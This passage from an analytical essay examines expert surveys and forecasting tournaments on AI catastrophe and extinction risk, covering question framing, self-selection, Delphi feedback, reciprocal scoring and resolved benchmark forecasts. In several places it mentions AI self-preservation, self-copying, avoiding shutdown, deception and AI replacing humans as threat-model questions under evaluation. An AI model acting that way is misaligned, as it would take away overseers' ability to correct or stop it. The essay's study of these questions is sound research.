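Grace is defending her own survey, and she accepts that some people may recognise AI Impacts' links to the AI safety community. But she has given critics the figures they need to argue with her, and AI Impacts has published its analysis code. Outsiders can therefore check much of the work, though they can't tell how the people who didn't reply would have answered.

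### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

The wording of a question can change the answer more than years of AI progress do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. These are the dates by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

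| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists largely of tasks. If machines could do every task better than a surgeon, it is hard to see what part of a surgeon's work they would still be unable to do for another 69 years. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so the difference in answers can't be explained by different kinds of people answering each one.

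Grace and her colleagues do not know what causes the difference. Only the question on tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question on occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a difficult example first may have made full automation seem further away.

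The form of the answer mattered too. Some respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their answers put that year 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied that a 50% chance was 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023.

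The surveys can still measure changes in opinion, because the team used nearly the same questions in each edition. Even the respondents whose answers implied 34 years expected the milestone sooner than the previous year's combined forecast of 37 years. But neither 2047 nor 2116 can be called the experts' real opinion. A campaigner for urgent regulation can accurately quote 2047 from the survey, and an opponent can accurately quote 2116 from the same survey.

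### Asking for probabilities or for worries

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the framing of the extinction questions and describes critics' concern that speculative futures distract attention from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. But Grace's survey covered these nearer risks too. In 2023, 86% of those asked thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

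To avoid suggesting any particular risk, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* reports the result. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team's complaint that researchers' varied views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

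The two surveys contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name false information as the greatest worry, because false information is already spreading. An open question measures what comes to mind first, so it would miss a risk that people consider serious but rarely think about. A question about extinction brings that risk to mind, and may lead someone with no previous opinion to give a number.

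AI Impacts points out that the London survey had a response rate of only 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed responses. The criticism is fair, though it makes AI Impacts' own survey look better.

### Agreement in a Delphi study

In a Delphi study, panel members answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used three rounds in late 2025. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks, partly on how likely each was to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy.

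The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of catastrophe above 10% if organisations continued their existing practices. Dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, and competition between developers tied for the highest average severity, and their probabilities of catastrophe were 21.5% and 16.6% respectively. With practical safeguards in place, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%.

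These figures are much higher than most estimates of extinction, partly because they use a much lower threshold, which a financial loss of $100 billion would meet. The research team acknowledges that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that a small change in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. The ratings are also difficult to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap heavily, so the ratings don't imply a chance that high, but asking the experts directly for the chance of at least one catastrophe would have made their overall view clearer.

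Self-selection may also have raised the ratings. People who agree to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk probably think the subject is important and may be more worried about it than their peers. A larger panel recruited in the same way would have the same bias.

Feedback between rounds can also narrow the range of estimates without adding evidence about the risk. Suppose five experts put a risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. They learn that the median is 10%, and each moves halfway towards it, giving new estimates of 6%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% and 25%. The range has halved from 38 percentage points to 19 and the median is the same, but the experts have learned only what the others think. As in the Zurich experiment, someone who saw only the final answers would be too confident in the group.

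Delphi studies have some protection against this. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and written reasons can correct a misunderstanding or introduce a fact that others had missed. The team hoped that several rounds would help separate stable agreement from premature agreement. Readers can judge whether that happened only if they can compare the first and last rounds and see why people changed their ratings. Someone who had misread the definition has a good reason to change a rating, but a change made because most of the others were lower adds no evidence.

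Many panel members are also credited as authors of the paper, for reviewing and editing it. They therefore helped to check a report based on their own ratings, so the long author list does not amount to outside endorsement. The panel did not control the calculations, because five core researchers, who declare no competing interests, designed the study and analysed the results.

The paper's introduction also shows how a survey figure can change as others repeat it. It says that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but that was the specialists' median, and the introduction does not give the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% alongside it.

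### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to see whether their familiarity with AI safety ideas was related to how worried they were. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading AI conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge.

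Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a badly behaved system. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

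Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. In Field's results, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which conflicts with the 37% in the results who knew at least a little about it.) The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

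Field suggests that communication about AI safety should therefore start by explaining the concepts, which makes sense if learning them changes people's minds. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and would know its terms even if the reading had not affected them. The test may also partly measure whether someone belongs to the AI safety community. Some of its terms, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", are rarely used elsewhere, and someone could understand the arguments without knowing these terms.

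A sceptic could draw the opposite lesson from the same survey. Safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with technical machine learning concepts than the other experts, so perhaps people worry because they know less about how AI works. Neither correlation shows whether the knowledge or the level of concern came first. The AI Impacts result is somewhat hard for either side to explain, because people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else.

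An experiment could help separate these explanations, and Field included a small one. Respondents rated their beliefs before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article. With about 28 people per text, the experiment could reliably detect only large changes, and reading a short text is a poor test of how years of study affect beliefs.

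The comparisons between professions are based on even fewer people. All nine of the safety researchers' average ratings are multiples of one-seventh (1.86, for example, is 13/7 rounded), which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same fellowship, with which Field was also affiliated, so their answers may reflect views within that fellowship more than those of safety researchers in general.

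### People outside the AI risk community

Comparing insiders with outsiders can reveal a difference that a survey of either group alone would miss. Suppose 90% of an AI company's staff but only 40% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, although both groups agreed about what AI could already do. They would then disagree mainly about how fast AI would improve.

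The staff might know better, since they could see unreleased models and the company's research. They would also have chosen to work there, many presumably because they expected rapid progress, and they would benefit financially if the company succeeded. Because they would share so much evidence, 90% agreement among them would count for far less than the same agreement among people in unrelated laboratories. By the end of 2030, it should be clear whether the staff or the sceptical majority of the public had forecast AI progress more accurately, although that would not settle which group was right about extinction.

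The University of Chicago's Clark Center has polled a panel of finance professors, who are outsiders to the AI field, about overvalued companies and concentrated investment. Its *AI Risks* (2026) begins with the publicity in September over Anthropic employees who feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and notes that cynics could see why AI companies might exaggerate the power of their technology before selling shares.

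Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* quotes some of the answers. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed that investment in AI puts the wider economy at risk, because he considered wars and financial crises more dangerous. Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania agreed that it does, pointing to AI companies' debts and to suppliers that finance their own customers. Nobody asked the professors to estimate the risk of human extinction, so their opinions neither support nor contradict such an estimate, and reporting the poll under the headline "Experts disagree about AI risk" would be accurate but misleading.

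The poll is less prone to self-selection than surveys of AI researchers. The Clark Center's *Finance Panel* regularly answers questions on many subjects, so its members did not join because they were worried or excited about AI. A standing panel of scientists from several fields could have the same advantage, although somebody would still have to choose its members.

### What a better sample would need

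Even a large change in researchers' answers is hard to interpret without details of the sample and the question. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may have become more worried since then, but the most cautious answer available in 2023 was "much slower", so people who would have chosen "stop" could not.

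A better survey would try harder to reach people who did not respond. Organisers could choose a few hundred of them at random, offer much higher payment, and telephone them if necessary. Suppose that 47% of the original respondents (15% of those invited) answered 10% or more, as reported earlier, but only 30% of the follow-up group did. If the follow-up group represents the other 85%, the figure for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 47% + 0.85 × 30%, or about 33%. This follow-up would cost more than another round of emails, but it would reveal more about non-response than thousands of additional volunteers would.

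Respondents should also say what evidence and which people they relied on, as Clarke asked people with AI timelines to do, so that organisers can estimate how much of the agreement came from shared sources. Adding questions that resolve within a year or two would show whether respondents have any skill at short-term AI forecasting. Researchers who disagree about the risk could write the questions together, which would make it harder for either side to choose wording that favours it.

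Researchers who survey AI experts must also decide whom to invite. People who publish at leading AI conferences know how to build AI systems, but many have never studied how a society responds to a dangerous technology. Safety researchers have studied catastrophe in more detail, but many chose that career because they were already worried. Economists, biologists and security specialists each understand part of the problem. Inviting only people with machine learning papers treats extinction mainly as a technical question. Requiring publications on AI safety excludes most people who considered the subject and decided it was not worth their time.

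If a survey pooled all these groups, its result would still depend on how many people came from each. Suppose 60 engineers each put the risk at 2% and 40 safety researchers each put it at 20%. The median of the pooled sample is 2%. With 40 engineers and 60 safety researchers, it would be 20%. Organisers can avoid this by publishing each group's answers separately, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on whom the organisers counted as an expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* takes this approach, comparing 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

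## Forecasting tournaments: unresolved risks and questions that have resolved

Participants in a forecasting tournament work on the questions for weeks or months, write down their reasons and compete for prizes. A survey question about extinction, by comparison, can take less than a minute to answer, and respondents seldom hear about it again. Some tournament questions also resolve early enough for the organisers to score them, which gives outsiders a rare chance to check whether experts on AI risk are good at forecasting AI.

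### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. (A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps these numbers, but its results include 88 superforecasters.) Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then moved into mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another mixed team. The institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for good forecasts.

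A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, for which Hadshar gives these medians:

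| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The 3% often quoted as the view of AI experts comes from only 29 experts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide as much information as about 3.1 independent experts. They may also have shared more than evidence, since about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

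Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for risks from biological threats and nuclear weapons. Some of this pattern could reflect sound reasoning, since AI might help someone make a pathogen. But it could also mean that a general expectation of danger or safety influences people's answers to every question, and that their answers about AI depend less on the details of AI than their written arguments suggest.

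The form of the question may also affect the estimates. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a much smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute had not tested it on the participants.

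The two groups disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers between different risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. After the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined allocating $50 billion in a world with no existing spending. A funder deciding where to put the next grant might therefore not need to know which group was right about extinction, but a government deciding whether to ban a technology would.

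### Why the arguments changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, although participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another. They say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating on clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will embarrass them.

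Karger and colleagues support this explanation by noting that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. However, an unbiased forecaster who expects danger only from AI systems much more capable than today's would show the same pattern, so the tournament could not distinguish between the two explanations.

Several participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the original reasoning by the time they came, and found most other people's notes hasty and hard to read. Another had wanted calls to examine the main disagreements, and doubted that written comments could handle such complicated subjects. A reader of the results pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed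 to the subject and so harder to persuade. Better conversations might have changed more minds, and the institute tried to arrange them the following year.

### How reciprocal scoring works

The institute could not pay people for being right about 2050 or 2100, so for questions about years after 2030 it asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants received a higher reciprocal score the closer their predictions were to what those groups said.

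A simplified case shows why this might reward careful work. The twelve biologists in the invented case gave a median of 2%, because none of them knew about the fault in the laboratory test. Suppose three forecasters try to predict that median, and each loses points equal to the square of the distance in percentage points:

| Forecaster | Preparation | Prediction | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Read the laboratory test | 3% | 1 |
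| Ben | Guessed | 10% | 64 |
| Carla | Read the test and discovered the fault | 7% | 25 |

Ana beats Ben because she has read what the biologists read. If skilled people usually reach sound conclusions, the easiest way for a forecaster to predict their answer is to study the evidence and work out the answer independently. Reciprocal scoring therefore gives forecasters a reason to study the evidence decades before the event.

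Carla knows the most about the risk but does worse than Ana. If she realised that the biologists had missed the fault, she could predict 2% and lose no points, but then her prediction would hide what she knew. Her best option would be to tell the biologists before they answered. If she convinced them and their median rose to 7%, her prediction would match it exactly. Combining reciprocal scoring with prizes for persuasion, as the tournament did, makes such persuasion more likely. It still leaves nobody to correct an error that everyone shares, because predictions are scored against the group's opinion.

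The tournament recorded everyone's own forecast separately, so a participant like Carla could predict that others would say 2% and still record her own forecast as 7%. Problems arise when someone uses reciprocal scores to decide whose own forecasts to trust. In both groups, participants with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth, it was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters.

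If good reciprocal scores indicate good judgment, these lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar cites some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate on short-range questions, though nobody knows whether this extends to forecasts for 2100. But she also notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have known what their friends would say.

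Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI tended to overestimate other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This would have lowered their reciprocal scores, which may explain part of the link between high scores and low estimates. But misjudging other participants' forecasts is not evidence that they were wrong about the risk itself.

The finding matters for people who rely on agreement to support their own estimates. If someone who puts the risk at 20% believes that most well-informed people say at least 10%, their estimate will seem moderately cautious. Learning that the median expert said 3%, and the median superforecaster less than half a percent, should at least remove the confidence they drew from imagined agreement. Karger and colleagues did not report how participants responded when they learned that they had misjudged others' views, but few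 changed their forecasts, even after months of seeing what others thought.

### Sceptics and worried experts in 2023

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute reports that eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

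Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. This was a reasonable way to recruit for a study of disagreement, which needs able representatives of both sides, and the institute chose the sceptics for their views as well. But the groups' medians cannot be used as estimates of what experts in general believe. If Open Philanthropy cited the concerned group's median as evidence of expert concern, it would partly be citing its own staff's choice of experts.

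At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the disagreement, since the institute judged that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's account of its own position, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

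The two sides agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years.

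The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

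One reader suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because anyone predicting a break with the past needs one, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. A second reader thought this was probably right, but replied that a complicated argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. This reader also thought the concerned group had more to lose by changing its mind, because its members believe their work may be among the most important in history. The point about forecasting records has some force, but superforecasters earned theirs mainly on short-range political and economic questions, where assuming that things change slowly usually works well. Their failure to be persuaded is weaker evidence when the question is whether that assumption will fail.

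Participants also looked for cruxes, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. The institute calculated that resolving one of the top cruxes would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 1.2 points. There is a mathematical reason to expect such a small effect. Anyone who expects future evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now, so people who still disagree after long discussion will rarely expect a single answer to bring their estimates together.

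Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their estimates. Relying on peers is sensible if they are likely to notice evidence first. It becomes circular if each person waits for the others, because the group could then keep its opinion long after its members had private reasons to doubt it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current project replaces a single long tournament with monthly surveys. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) looked for prominent experts whom policymakers would probably consult, including highly cited AI scientists, economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The original panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public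 answer the same questions.

Choosing people by prominence makes the panel less dependent on the AI safety community than the 2023 project was, but prominent experts can share blind spots too. Open Philanthropy also funds this project, along with the investor Craig Falls. Arvind Narayanan, whose criticism of extinction probabilities appears earlier, co-wrote the paper, which offers some protection because someone who doubts the value of a forecast is more likely to notice overreach in a question or conclusion.

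The panel's early answers give little support to the idea that each profession's interests determine its forecasts. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in only 7.8% of 408 comparisons, compared with about 5% expected by chance. People within each profession disagreed widely. However, only 20 of the industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, and the developers' chief executives have forecast much faster progress than the median expert on the panel.

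A median can also hide how much the members' estimates differ. In the survey covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions about AI in science. One question asked for the chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

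Published data, such as benchmark scores or cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, will settle who was right on many questions. The institute still has to interpret the rules. In 2026 it asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released them. That follows the wording of the question, but someone mainly interested in whether governments would step in might have counted the suspension.

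The panel itself will judge the outcome of broader questions. For one, experts estimated what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid AI progress best described the world. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of a rapid scenario. But a forecaster who was certain that 23 in every 100 members would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, despite being sure that most of the panel would reject that scenario. So would a forecaster who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. After readers objected, the institute changed its wording to describe an expected share of the votes.

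The panel's question about artificial general intelligence avoids this mistake because forecasters estimate the probability of a majority vote. A separate group could cast the votes at little extra cost, so the forecasters would not have to judge their own forecasts.

Outsiders have also challenged how the institute summarises its results. A 2026 survey asked superforecasters when AI would beat ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability that the institute created. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objected that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it also has an interest in how soon people expect AI to replace them. The institute had published the full report, so readers could check both organisations' summaries against it.

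### The panel's 2026 forecasts

Between May and June 2026, the institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe if progress up to 2030 turned out to be slow or rapid. In the slow case, AI would be no more than a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

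| AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, as in the tournament. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of one by 2100 without assuming any particular rate of progress, which is higher than the panel's median even for rapid progress. The superforecasters' 2.13% was close to the panel's figure for slow progress. Opinions may have changed since 2022, but the method of choosing experts also changed, and the medians alone can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

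Both groups thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, although superforecasters had been the less worried group in the tournament.

By spring 2026 they had also come to expect advanced AI slightly sooner than the experts did, with a median date of 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. Both dates assume that a majority of the panel will recognise artificial general intelligence before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the median date alone leaves out a great deal of uncertainty.

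The Forecasting Research Institute also compared 264 experts' and superforecasters' ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 with the ratings they gave nine months earlier. On the scale they used, 7 meant a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 meant a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, a change in membership cannot explain the increase. They had more evidence by 2026, but they could also see how other people's expectations were changing.

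### How the resolved forecasts did

The tournament's questions about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, have produced the clearest comparison of insiders and outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

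| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts came closer every time. The likelihood ratio described earlier roughly measures how much this should count in their favour. On MATH, the experts gave the actual outcome 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The ratios for the other three questions were 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplying all four gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

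But this treats the four results as separate evidence, even though language models improved on all of them for largely the same reasons. How well someone did on every question would have depended on whether they expected rapid general progress. If the four results amount to little more than one observation, the ratio is closer to 3, which still gives the experts a modest advantage.

Their forecasts for climate technology suggest another reason for caution. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Experts predicted more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more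 accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Some of their success with AI may therefore come from a general optimism about technology that happened to suit AI.

Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that projected existing trends, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions favoured such rules, because they asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. It was somewhat more accurate than assuming no change, but no more accurate than projecting the trend.

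The newer panel has had similar trouble forecasting AI. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. A difference of two or three problems is weak evidence of a sudden leap, but it was enough for GPT-5.2 to reach the score predicted for 2030 several years early.

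Another forecast came close to resolving while the survey was still open. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours with an 80% success rate. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could already complete tasks that take 3.1 hours.

Forecasters with stronger expectations of AI progress have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people whom AI Digest, a publication about AI, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. They were forecasting scores about a year ahead:

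| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record, and it shows that forecasters can avoid underestimating AI progress. These forecasters were not necessarily more skilled than the tournament's, who had to look two or three years ahead and made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. The organisations behind the analysis, including the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, also have a similar outlook to these forecasters. This overlap matters less here than it would for a forecast of extinction, because readers can compare the predictions with published scores.

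The same people predicted AI's effects outside benchmarks less accurately than they predicted benchmark progress. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

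### From short-range forecasts to long-range risk

The experts' better record on benchmarks is a reason to listen to them about when AI will gain new abilities, but a much weaker reason to accept their estimates of extinction. In the 2023 project, both sides gave nearly the same probability of very capable AI by 2100, yet their estimates of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. So even perfect forecasts of AI's abilities would have left most of their disagreement about catastrophe unsettled.

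The institute later asked the tournament's participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose to 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The remaining difference concerned matters about which benchmark scores give little information: the goals such systems would have, what they could do to people who resisted, and how governments and companies would react.

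Short-range results can still change a reasonable estimate of the risk. Someone might accept the panel's figures for 2100, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and ignore the possibilities in between. If they give rapid progress a 25% chance, the overall risk is 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). If repeated underestimates of AI progress persuade them to raise that chance to 50%, the risk becomes 6%. The record of resolved questions supports raising the chance, though perhaps not all the way to 50%. It doesn't confirm the 2% and 10% figures, which come from judgment alone.

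The near-zero correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risk supports the same conclusion, but it is not conclusive. With only 38 questions, many on related subjects, luck has a large effect on anyone's score and could hide a real relationship. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so a year's results could not show which group was more likely to be right, even about timing.

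*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a similar gap in knowledge about AI forecasters. They now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of questions. The useful tests for both human and AI forecasters would be questions about outcomes that fall between benchmark results and catastrophes.

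Some of those questions resolve in 2030. The sceptics in the 2023 project said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect them more than further theory, and the concerned group said years of progress without such behaviour would make them less worried. If evaluators find AI systems that can copy themselves and resist shutdown, or look hard and find none, each side will have to decide whether to change its estimate as it said it would.

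## Language models as stand-ins for human experts

Language models have no careers to protect and can answer thousands of questions without tiring, but using them in place of human experts may not avoid circular validation. Models learn from human writing, and much of the writing on AI risk comes from the small community whose judgment needs checking.

Suppose the twelve biologists in the invented case publish their median of 2%, and the company then asks a language model for an estimate. If the biologists' report is in the model's training data or search results, the model may answer 2% and give a fluent explanation. The directors would then have a thirteenth estimate based on the same faulty test. Asking three more models won't help if they all learned from the same report. If the company uses its own model, it has also trained the system that produces the estimate.

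### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

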